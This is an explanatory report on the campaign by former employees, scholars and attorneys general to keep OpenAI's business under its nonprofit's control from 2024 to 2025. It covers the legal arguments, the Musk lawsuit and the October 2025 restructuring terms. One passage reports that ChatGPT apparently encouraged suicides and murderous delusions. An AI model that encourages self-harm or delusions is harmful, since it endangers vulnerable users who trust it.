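# The campaign to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control, 2024–2025

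## How did nonprofit control of OpenAI work, and what did the company propose to change?

In December 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed to end its founding nonprofit's control of the business. Former employees, legal scholars and advocacy groups asked a federal court and the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. OpenAI revised it and completed a restructuring on 28 October 2025. Under the new structure, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the sole power to appoint the directors of a new company, OpenAI Group PBC, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

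### From charity to capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 because they did not want a commercial company to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They had in mind Google, which had bought DeepMind, the leading AI laboratory of the time. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general from former OpenAI employees, academics and nonprofit groups, quotes a May 2015 email in which Altman wrote that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

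OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, which had no shareholders to satisfy and looked affordable at the time. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) recalled that it had expected progress to depend more on top researchers' ideas than on supercomputers. Donors gave $137 million in cash, and cloud providers added computing credits and discounts. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the nonprofit under Delaware law, now states that its charitable purpose, which OpenAI calls its mission, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is one way to pursue that mission, but OpenAI wrote in its Charter, a statement of principles, that it would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the same outcome.

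The expectation about supercomputers turned out to be wrong. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company's lawyers told California that GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, had required over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. By 2019 OpenAI thought it would have to raise about $10 billion, far more than donors would give, and a nonprofit cannot sell shares. So in March 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money. The nonprofit moved assets into the subsidiary in exchange for a stake that, according to the lawyers, matched an independent valuation of those assets. It also received a claim on all profit left after investors and employees had received their maximum.

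OpenAI could instead have become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. Asked in 2019 why it had not, Brockman replied, in a post that Not for Private Gain cites, that OpenAI had needed to "custom-write rules". His examples were a fiduciary duty (a legally enforceable duty of loyalty and care) to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit. Five years later, OpenAI proposed to adopt the PBC form.

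### The six safeguards

In May 2023 Altman, by then chief executive, told a United States Senate subcommittee that this unusual structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission. His testimony is a useful guide to the safeguards because OpenAI then had no public plan to remove them.

Nonprofit control meant that the nonprofit's board had the legal power to direct the company that builds and sells the AI. The nonprofit was the general partner of OpenAI LP and so ran the partnership. Investors and employees were limited partners with a claim on profits. The board used its power most visibly in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed him, and he was back within days. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote to the attorneys general that the nonprofit had since acted as "little more than a rubber stamp". OpenAI's lawyers answered similar criticism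 by pointing to five new independent directors and a stricter policy on conflicts of interest. The board kept its legal power, but Altman's return suggests that a board may find it hard to act against the company's own staff.

Directors also had a duty to put the mission first. OpenAI LP's operating agreement, quoted in Frazier's *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (2025), provided that the mission and the Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". In *OpenAI LP*, the post that announced the new structure, OpenAI (2019) wrote that every investor and employee had signed an agreement accepting this priority, even if it cost them their whole stake. Altman told the senators that the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity and that OpenAI's investors came after that.

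The third safeguard was a majority-independent board. Under the 2019 rules, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including payouts. By 2023 Altman was saying that most directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity. The 2019 rules still allowed some ties to investors. Reid Hoffman, for example, sat on the first board after the change while his charitable foundation was an investor.

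Profit caps limited what investors and employees could earn. OpenAI set the cap for its first investors at 100 times their investment and expected lower multiples in later rounds. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. A cap this high has no effect on an investment that returns fifty times its cost. It was meant for a case in which AGI made its owner richer than any existing company, and most of the money would then have gone to the nonprofit.

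OpenAI's commercial arrangements did not cover AGI. OpenAI's largest partner, Microsoft, had contractual rights to the company's earlier systems but not to AGI. "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern," Altman told the Senate when discussing Microsoft. The nonprofit could therefore have decided to license AGI cheaply, restrict its use or hand control of it to a public body.

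The last safeguard, the stop-and-assist commitment, comes from the Charter rather than Altman's list. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The aim was to avoid a race that left no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, and OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was value-aligned, so the promise was loose. It still had some legal weight, because the 2019 structure made advancing the Charter's aims the subsidiary's primary fiduciary obligation.

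### Who can enforce the mission

A charity's beneficiaries are usually too many and too scattered to defend their own interests, and members of the public generally cannot sue its directors. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charity have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", and that the state's attorney general is responsible for protecting the beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. California also has authority because OpenAI has its headquarters and holds charitable assets there. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) later signed with OpenAI cites a state law that extends this supervision to nonprofits incorporated elsewhere.

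Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, by contrast, requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. The balancing requirement creates no duty to those people or to the intended beneficiaries of the public benefit. The section also sets a lenient test for balancing decisions, which satisfy a director's duties if the director was properly informed, had no personal interest in the outcome and did not choose something that nobody of sound judgment would accept.

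Section 367 restricts who may sue over the balance to plaintiffs who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI in Regulator Talks to Become For-Profit Company* (2024) put OpenAI's value at $157 billion. At that value, plaintiffs would need about $3.1 billion worth of stock if the company were unlisted, but only $2 million worth if it were listed.

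To see how the two bodies of law differ in practice, suppose OpenAI has a new model ready for release, but its safety staff want three more months to investigate signs that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The delay would make the company miss its revenue target for the year.

Under the 2019 structure, a nonprofit director has to decide which course better serves the mission. The director can consider revenue, because it pays for computing power and research, and the Charter says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to have any influence over AGI. But the director may not accept a danger to the public for the sake of investors' returns. If the board did so, the attorney general of Delaware or California could sue. Investors would have little ground to complain about a delay, because they agreed in writing that the Charter came first.

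A director of an ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC) must consider investors' returns for their own sake, together with the public benefit and the interests of people at risk, and may decide either to delay a risky release or to go ahead with it. Courts would normally uphold either decision if the directors had informed themselves and had no personal conflict of interest. Only stockholders with large enough holdings could challenge how the directors balanced these interests, and most of them would have a financial reason to prefer the release. Neither the people in danger nor an attorney general acting for them could sue on that ground.

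A nonprofit board and a PBC board might make the same choice in many cases. Nonprofit directors can often find a mission-based reason to release a product, which an attorney general would have to rebut, and a conscientious PBC board is free to delay the release. The difference matters most when a board is not conscientious, because nobody can compel a PBC to put the safety of its public beneficiaries first.

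### The December 2024 proposal

OpenAI published its plan on 27 December 2024. The for-profit subsidiary would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the subsidiary for PBC shares, at a valuation set by independent financial advisers. It would also hire its own staff to pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI predicted that the nonprofit would become one of the best-resourced in history.

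The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* noted that OpenAI had not explicitly said that control would move to the for-profit side. But the words "run and control" are hard to read any other way, and the Delaware Department of Justice later said the first plan would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the business. The announcement addressed only two of the six safeguards.

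| Safeguard in the 2019 structure | Effect of the December 2024 proposal |
|---|---|
| Control by the nonprofit board | Ends; the PBC runs the business |
| Directors' duty to the mission | Gives way to a duty to balance the mission against stockholders' and other interests |
| Majority-independent board | Not addressed |
| Profit caps | Not addressed, though ordinary shares normally carry no cap |
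| AGI reserved to the nonprofit | Not addressed; by default the PBC would own what it built |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Not addressed |

Press reports filled some of the gaps. Fortune (2024) expected both the limit on returns and the special treatment of AGI to change, and quoted OpenAI's remark that it now thought of the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". Not for Private Gain cited reports that recent investors had made their money conditional on removing the cap, and that OpenAI and Microsoft had discussed dropping the clause that kept AGI from Microsoft. The plan left open how large the nonprofit's stake would be and who would sit on the PBC's board. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, asked how the company would distribute voting rights (The Decoder, *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former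 executives*, 2024). A large stake with ordinary votes might have left the nonprofit with real influence, but without votes it would have been a passive investor. With 2% of the shares it could at least have sued over how the board balanced competing interests, under the same lenient test as any other stockholder.

OpenAI's main reason for the change was the need to raise capital. It wrote that it again needed more money than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Its lawyers later told California that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. Rivals could also offer recruits ordinary stock, while OpenAI offered capped profit interests that few people understood. The lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds for this reason, and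 that those who did invest had set conditions. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) reported that OpenAI had promised to convert within two years or let investors take their money back. OpenAI confirmed in an April 2025 court filing that some investors could withdraw from funding commitments, or reclaim their money with interest, if it failed to simplify its capital structure.

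This is good evidence that the caps made fundraising harder. It is weaker evidence that the nonprofit had to give up control, because a company can issue ordinary shares and still let a charity choose its directors. OpenAI gave one reason that did concern control, which was that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider" what the investors funding the mission wanted. But that restriction was the second safeguard, which OpenAI had presented in 2019 as a merit of the design. In May 2025 its lawyers used the same argument about needing capital to defend a revised plan that kept the nonprofit in charge.

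The attorneys general of Delaware and California began questioning OpenAI before it published the proposal. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened her review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the planned conversion. She wrote to OpenAI's lawyers that her office should see the terms of any transaction before it took effect, and that charitable assets should not pass to private interests "without due consideration". Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, replied that the nonprofit would continue to exist and would receive full value for its stake. In California, OpenAI was in preliminary talks with Attorney General Rob Bonta's office by early November. On 6 December, one of Bonta's deputies wrote to the company as part of what the office called an ongoing investigation. The deputy cited the clauses in OpenAI's founding documents that dedicate its assets irrevocably to its charitable purpose,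 and asked it to explain by 8 January 2025 what those assets were worth and how it intended to transfer them. The Markup could not learn from the office whether OpenAI had answered.

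## What did the campaigners argue, and how did the court and OpenAI respond?

Members of the public generally could not sue to stop OpenAI's plan, so its critics wrote to the attorneys general and asked a judge to hear them in a lawsuit that someone else had brought.

Encode, a youth-led group that works on AI policy and had co-sponsored a California AI safety bill, went to court first, in December 2024. Twelve former OpenAI employees followed in April 2025. Later that month Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and nine other former employees signed Not for Private Gain, the open letter to the attorneys general. Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers on Encode's brief, also signed the letter, for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST).

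EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, was more concerned with money. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) reported in *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon Its Nonprofit* that dozens of groups had asked Attorney General Rob Bonta in January to investigate, because they feared billions of dollars in charitable assets would pass into private hands. By April the coalition had about 50 members.

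The Midas Project, a watchdog group, focused on disclosure. In June 2025 it worked with the Tech Oversight Project to publish the OpenAI Files, an online collection of material about OpenAI's governance, leadership and safety practices. In August it organised an open letter asking OpenAI, among other things, whether it would keep its profit caps and its legal duty to put the mission ahead of profit.

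### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and others, arguing that his gifts had created a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use the money for the purpose he gave it for. He asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal court in Oakland, for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the restructuring until a trial. A judge deciding whether to grant one considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win and, if the order would affect outsiders, whether it would serve the public interest.

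Encode addressed the public interest in its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), filed on 27 December 2024. (An amicus brief is a filing by people who are not parties to a case but ask to inform the court.) Encode began by noting that Altman had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If AI was that dangerous, Encode argued, the public was safer with a developer that had a legal duty to the public than with one that could balance safety against stockholders' returns.

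The brief also pointed to a safeguard that Altman had left out of his Senate testimony. In an October 2022 text message that OpenAI itself had published, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". A nonprofit that merely owned shares in a public benefit corporation (PBC) would not have that power.

Encode overstated another argument when it asked how a company that had to seek a return for investors could legally keep the stop-and-assist commitment and help a competitor. Delaware's lenient test for balancing decisions would probably protect PBC directors who chose to help, but the greater risk was that nothing would require them to do so.

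Finally, Encode argued that control over AGI was a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price. OpenAI had warned investors that it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. Encode wrote that if OpenAI believed this, no sum could compensate the nonprofit for losing control.

OpenAI and its co-defendant Microsoft did not consent to the filing. Gonzalez Rogers accepted it anyway, along with a brief from Delaware's attorney general, according to *A Different Take on the Musk v OpenAI Preliminary Injunction*. But on 4 March 2025 she refused the injunction because whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust "remains a toss-up", as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She found the founders' early emails suggestive but not enough, and some evidence implied that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit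 company himself. Fortune (2025) reported that she offered to bring the trial forward. Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* pointed out that she also stressed that the attorneys general, unlike Musk, clearly had standing, the legal right to bring such a challenge.

On 11 April, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed a brief for twelve former employees who had worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024, most of them in safety or policy roles. They wrote that OpenAI had used nonprofit control to recruit staff and had regularly assured them that this control was critical to the mission. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) summarises their account of a staff meeting in late 2020, at which Altman reportedly said that the nonprofit's oversight was critical to putting safety and broad benefits ahead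 of short-term financial gain. They argued that if the nonprofit agreed to give up its controlling role, this "would fundamentally violate its mission", as quoted in NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*.

In a harsher personal statement, Todor Markov, one of the twelve, accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he had known about OpenAI making departing employees sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Markov concluded that the Charter had been "a smoke screen" to attract idealistic talent. He now worked at Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, which would lose value if Musk won. Markov and his colleagues could testify first-hand to what OpenAI had told its staff, but his view that its leaders had never meant it was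 an inference.

The former employees objected in their brief that the nonprofit would lose control of OpenAI. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", but it could continue to exist without having control. A month later, OpenAI's lawyers quoted the brief to California's attorney general to support their claim that the 2019 structure had upheld the charitable mission.

Gonzalez Rogers refused to admit the former employees' brief. In a footnote to her order on the defendants' motions to dismiss, she wrote that it contained factual assertions and did not help her understand the legal issues. A motion to dismiss tests whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would amount to a legal claim, so new testimony from outsiders has little relevance. Encode, by contrast, had filed while she was considering an injunction, when the public interest was relevant. In refusing the brief,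 she did not judge whether the former employees' account was accurate.

The case came to trial in spring 2026, after OpenAI completed its restructuring. Musk wanted the defendants to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and to dismantle the for-profit company. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft.

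Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He filed in August 2024, so the claim was too late if he had known of the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI argued that he had known by then, because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and it created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, or at least that he was unaware of it until then.

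In Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the verdict a substantive decision, while Musk's lawyer Steven Molo stressed that it included no finding on breach of charitable trust. Molo was right that the jurors made no such finding, since they stopped at the first question on their form. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal. According to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the time limit for suing expired was a question of fact, and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

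### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

In April 2025 Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, told Lovely that only Musk's lawsuit or the two attorneys general could enforce the mission, and that the lawsuit would not produce a verdict that year. Dorff was one of more than 30 people who signed Not for Private Gain, which appeared on 23 April. The signatories also included the ten former employees and three Nobel laureates: the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

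Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring and keep the existing safeguards. It also gave them thirteen questions to put to OpenAI, including what had changed between May 2023, when Altman praised the safeguards to the Senate, and September 2024; which directors would receive equity; and who could act if the new company did something clearly harmful to humanity.

The signatories thought the nonprofit needed more than its existing legal powers, because those powers had not stopped management from trying to remove them. They wanted the board to have its own staff and budget, regular information about possible conflicts with the mission, and a majority of directors with no personal interest in the for-profit. They also asked the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring.

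OpenAI's most detailed public defence is its lawyers' letter of 15 May 2025 to Bonta, which responds to a petition from EyesOnOpenAI rather than to Not for Private Gain. EyesOnOpenAI had petitioned Bonta on 9 April to halt the restructuring, establish the value of the nonprofit's assets and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI. Before the lawyers replied, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, so they could write that the petition attacked "a restructuring that is not being contemplated". Lovely's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025) objects that the petition had accurately described the plan as the public understood it in April. The lawyers' letter still addresses many of the same issues as Not for Private Gain, and the two can be compared step by step.

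#### What the mission requires

Not for Private Gain starts from the wording of OpenAI's charitable purpose, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The signatories argued that OpenAI's wish to build AGI must give way to this purpose when the two conflict. They quoted Brockman, who had said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". They argued that OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard, but did not claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly.

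OpenAI's lawyers quoted the same purpose, but elsewhere in their letter they described the mission as "to build AGI that benefits all of humanity". The difference matters because almost anything that helps OpenAI raise money serves a mission to build AGI, but if the mission is to make sure that AGI goes well, OpenAI has to show that its own success makes a good outcome more likely. The wording of the certificate of incorporation and the Charter's promise to help a rival in some circumstances support the campaigners' reading.

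#### Whether the law forbids giving up control

The Delaware decision *Oberly v. Kirby* gives a charity's directors a special duty to its purpose. Under that decision, an action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals is contrary to its certificate and *ultra vires*, or beyond the corporation's legal powers, even if directors with no personal interest approve it. Not for Private Gain argued that giving up control was such a threat, because the nonprofit would lose its means of directing how OpenAI developed AGI, and the attorneys general would lose their means of enforcing the mission.

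Rose Chan Loui, who directs UCLA's centre on philanthropy and nonprofits, similarly told Lovely that the plan amounted to a change of purpose, for which OpenAI would have to go to court. Dorff said that a charity seeking such a change had to meet the very steep burden of showing that its existing mission was no longer viable.

OpenAI's lawyers focused on the coalition's charge that OpenAI had failed to protect charitable assets. They replied that those assets were mainly the nonprofit's stakes in the for-profit, that these had never been used for private purposes, and that the nonprofit had received fair value for what it transferred in 2019. They argued that the precedents cited in the petition differed from OpenAI's case. One of them concerned telemarketers who raised money for charities under false pretences. They also argued that a charity may pursue its mission through a company it controls,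 and gave the example of the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary develops the Firefox browser.

None of this shows that a charity may give up such control. The Mozilla example actually supports the campaigners, who wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to keep controlling its company. The lawyers mainly answered that control was no longer at stake, so they did not need to defend the December plan, and the *Oberly* argument went untested. That argument was serious, but its success would have depended on whether a court agreed that losing control threatened the charity's purpose.

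#### Whether money could replace control

OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would be richly funded. Not for Private Gain compared this to an imagined nonprofit, devoted to the safe development of nuclear technology, selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. However useful the grants, that nonprofit would have given up its best means of pursuing its own purpose. The signatories added that OpenAI's nonprofit might be paid nothing for control, because the plan would exchange its existing economic interest for shares and OpenAI had put no value on the nonprofit's power to run the company.

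The campaigners disagreed about how much the fair value of the charitable assets mattered. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the California coalition, thought it crucial that the attorney general establish their fair market value. A former employee told Lovely that fair value was "just the wrong question". Giving the nonprofit a larger stake could settle a dispute about value but would not restore its authority over safety. Musk had complicated the matter in February 2025 by leading a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's lawyers dismissed the bid as a sham and said it was irrelevant in any case because control would not change hands.

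The claim that control is priceless assumes that the nonprofit's board can use it. The board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023 casts doubt on that. The coalition had argued that employees backed him to protect their financial stakes, and OpenAI's lawyers said there was "zero support for that outrageous claim". But a former employee who had signed the staff letter backing Altman told Lovely that employees were in the middle of a share sale at the time, that some had millions of dollars at stake, and that many did not trust Altman but feared the company would collapse. One anonymous account cannot establish why hundreds of people signed, but it identifies a financial pressure that a future board might face again, which supports the open letter's demand for a stronger board.

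#### Whether OpenAI's success serves the mission

OpenAI's lawyers argued that without more capital the company would fall behind businesses that had no charitable mission, and that a few powerful people might end up controlling AGI. They cited Musk's company xAI, which had raised more than $12 billion. The Charter's statement that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge gives this argument some support.

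Not for Private Gain had anticipated this argument, which works only if humanity would be better off with OpenAI in the lead than with one of its competitors. The signatories doubted that it would. They cited reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet a release date and had broken a promise to give 20% of its computing power to the team working on the safety of future AGI. They wrote that OpenAI differed from its rivals mainly in its nonprofit's duty to humanity, which the plan would remove. If the concern was that a Chinese company might build AGI first, OpenAI could help another American developer.

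The two sides agreed that OpenAI's structure made it harder to compete, but disagreed about whether that disadvantage was worth accepting. It is also unclear how large the disadvantage was. Lovely thinks the lawyers' statement that many investors had stayed away contradicts Bloomberg's report that investors had offered more than OpenAI wanted to raise in October 2024. The two could both be true, since a funding round can attract more money than a company wants even when some investors decline. But in that case, the refusals had not left OpenAI short of funds in that round.

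### Claims about Musk, and the subpoenas

OpenAI also questioned its critics' motives. Its lawyers told Bonta in a letter that its "most powerful detractors", many of whom stood to profit if it failed, had "sponsored a false narrative" about it. They named Musk and said the coalition's legal positions echoed those of OpenAI's competitors. The letter contains no evidence that Musk funded or directed the coalition. Similar arguments are weak evidence of coordination, because Musk and the nonprofits relied on the same founding documents and charity law.

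Aguilar complained to Lovely that OpenAI was implying that the coalition worked with Musk, while emailing its members to offer a partnership built on trust. The organisers of Not for Private Gain said that they had received no money from OpenAI's competitors, including Musk, and that none of their signatories worked for one. OpenAI had responded to their letter in April by saying that "some of these former employees" now worked at Anthropic. Markov, who had joined the court brief, did work there, but the organisers said that none of the former employees who signed the open letter did (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*).

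Later in 2025, OpenAI used the Musk lawsuit to serve subpoenas, legal demands for documents, on several advocacy groups, including Encode and the Midas Project. That October, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote on social media that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home and that it demanded his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety law. He said OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said OpenAI had asked for details of his group's funding and of its contacts with journalists and former employees.

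Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied publicly that Encode had entered the case in support of Musk's position, and that OpenAI had good reason to ask who was funding Encode. Encode had supported only Musk's request to stop the restructuring, and its brief stated that only Encode and its lawyers had paid for the brief. OpenAI did not have to take that statement on trust, so asking about Musk's money was somewhat relevant to the lawsuit, but messages about a state safety law are much harder to connect with it.

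## How did the plan change, and what did the October 2025 agreements require?

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the most contested part of its plan, announcing in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025) that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. The for-profit subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation (PBC), with the nonprofit as a large shareholder. OpenAI also confirmed that it would remove the profit caps. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

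Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) pointed out that a future nonprofit board could, in theory, dismiss the company's leadership again. Investors seemed calm about this. SoftBank had recently invested $30 billion and could take back $10 billion if the restructuring stalled. Lovely reported in his newsletter, Obsolete, that SoftBank's finance chief told an earnings call that "nothing has really changed" for the firm.

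### What "control" left open

OpenAI had not explained what the nonprofit's control would consist of. On 12 May the organisers of the April open letter wrote to the attorneys general again. Not for Private Gain (2025) assumed that the nonprofit would have enough votes to choose the PBC's directors, and argued that this power would not keep the mission ahead of profit.

A PBC's directors must balance the mission against stockholders' interests, whoever appoints them. If they favoured profit, the nonprofit could replace them, but their successors would have the same duty and might feel obliged to make the same choice. A controlling stockholder also does not run the company. The letter cited the Delaware Supreme Court's observation that holding most of the votes is different from having "active control". If the nonprofit stopped managing the business directly, the attorneys general would lose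 influence too, because they can hold a charity's directors to account only for powers the directors have.

The point about successors is slightly overstated, because Delaware's lenient test for balancing decisions would let new directors favour the mission, and a determined nonprofit could keep appointing directors who wanted to. But neither the nonprofit nor a state could compel directors to favour it.

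The letter therefore asked for a clause in the PBC's certificate of incorporation making the mission and the Charter the directors' primary duty. It also asked the states to give the nonprofit at least the powers it already had, including the power to dismiss directors and executives, or to create another independent means of enforcement.

Three days later OpenAI's lawyers told California that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint PBC directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. A sale of the company or a change to its mission would also require the nonprofit's consent. But they confirmed that directors would have to balance the mission against other interests. Tyler Whitmer, who signed the letter, argued in *Emergency pod*, an interview about the May plan, that the press was wrong to call it a big shift. In his view, the plan replaced the attorneys general with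 shareholders "who may or may not have any power".

### Why OpenAI reversed course

Pressure from the attorneys general is the best-supported explanation for OpenAI's change of plan. The Delaware Department of Justice said the change came after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, said in May that the board had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general's offices. Jennings had reason to claim the credit and OpenAI had reason to look cooperative, but their accounts agree, and either state could have gone to court while investors were waiting for the restructuring.

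The effect of public advocacy is harder to isolate. OpenAI reversed course 12 days after the open letter and less than four weeks after the California coalition's petition. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, a November 2025 interview, Whitmer said the attorneys general faced a wealthy opponent and outside groups had put "wind at their back". He was judging his own work, and both offices had begun asking questions before most of the campaign started. Advocacy probably strengthened officials who already had doubts, but there is little evidence that it directly changed the board's mind.

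OpenAI may also have wanted protection from Musk. In February 2025, just after the board rejected the bid from Musk's group, the Financial Times reported that the company was considering special voting rights for its nonprofit. *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) explained that such rights could help it fend off a hostile takeover and overrule other investors. According to Hairsine, Taylor testified at the 2026 trial that the bid had surprised him because for-profit investors wanted to acquire the nonprofit while Musk was suing in its defence.

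OpenAI was thus considering a form of nonprofit control two months before the petition and the open letter. Fear of a takeover could explain the special voting shares, but it doesn't explain why directors must ignore profit in safety decisions, because that rule would not keep out a bidder. The rule more likely came from the states.

### The October agreements

The details took almost six more months to negotiate. In September the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions. They called the recent deaths unacceptable and said that the company's charitable mission required it to release AI safely. OpenAI also had some leverage. Lovely wrote in Obsolete that its executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if the restructuring failed. Altman later wrote that he had assured Bonta that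 OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued.

Bonta's office and OpenAI made their agreement on 27 October, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. The two documents have matching terms on the main points. Neither party can end the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) alone, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes about it. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not for Private Gain compared the outcome with the 2019 structure and the December 2024 plan. The main differences are these:

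| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full management control | A minority stockholder's rights | Appoints and can remove PBC directors; can halt releases |
| Mission and profit | Mission always first | Directors balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security; otherwise a balance |
| Majority-independent board | Yes | Not addressed | Yes, but the PBC's board decides who is independent |
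| Profit caps | Yes, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Not addressed | No |
| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or about 9–19% | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Control of AGI | Nonprofit | PBC by default | PBC, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Not addressed | In the Charter, but not in the PBC's certificate |
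| State oversight of the business | Through the nonprofit's full control | Almost none | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreements |

#### Appointing and removing directors

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the PBC through special shares called Class N stock. While the Foundation holds these shares, only its board can appoint the PBC's directors. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or material assets, issue more Class N stock, or weaken the rights attached to that stock. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the shares.

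The Foundation can also remove directors, but so can other stockholders. According to Not for Private Gain's reading of the PBC's certificate, stockholders can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, though those other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

At closing, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the equity, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors 47%. If each share carries one vote, the other shareholders have enough votes to reach two thirds without the Foundation, but only if Microsoft joins them and about nine in ten of their shares support the removal. To block it, the Foundation would need allies with just over 7% of the shares, or more if the company issues new stock that reduces the Foundation's percentage.

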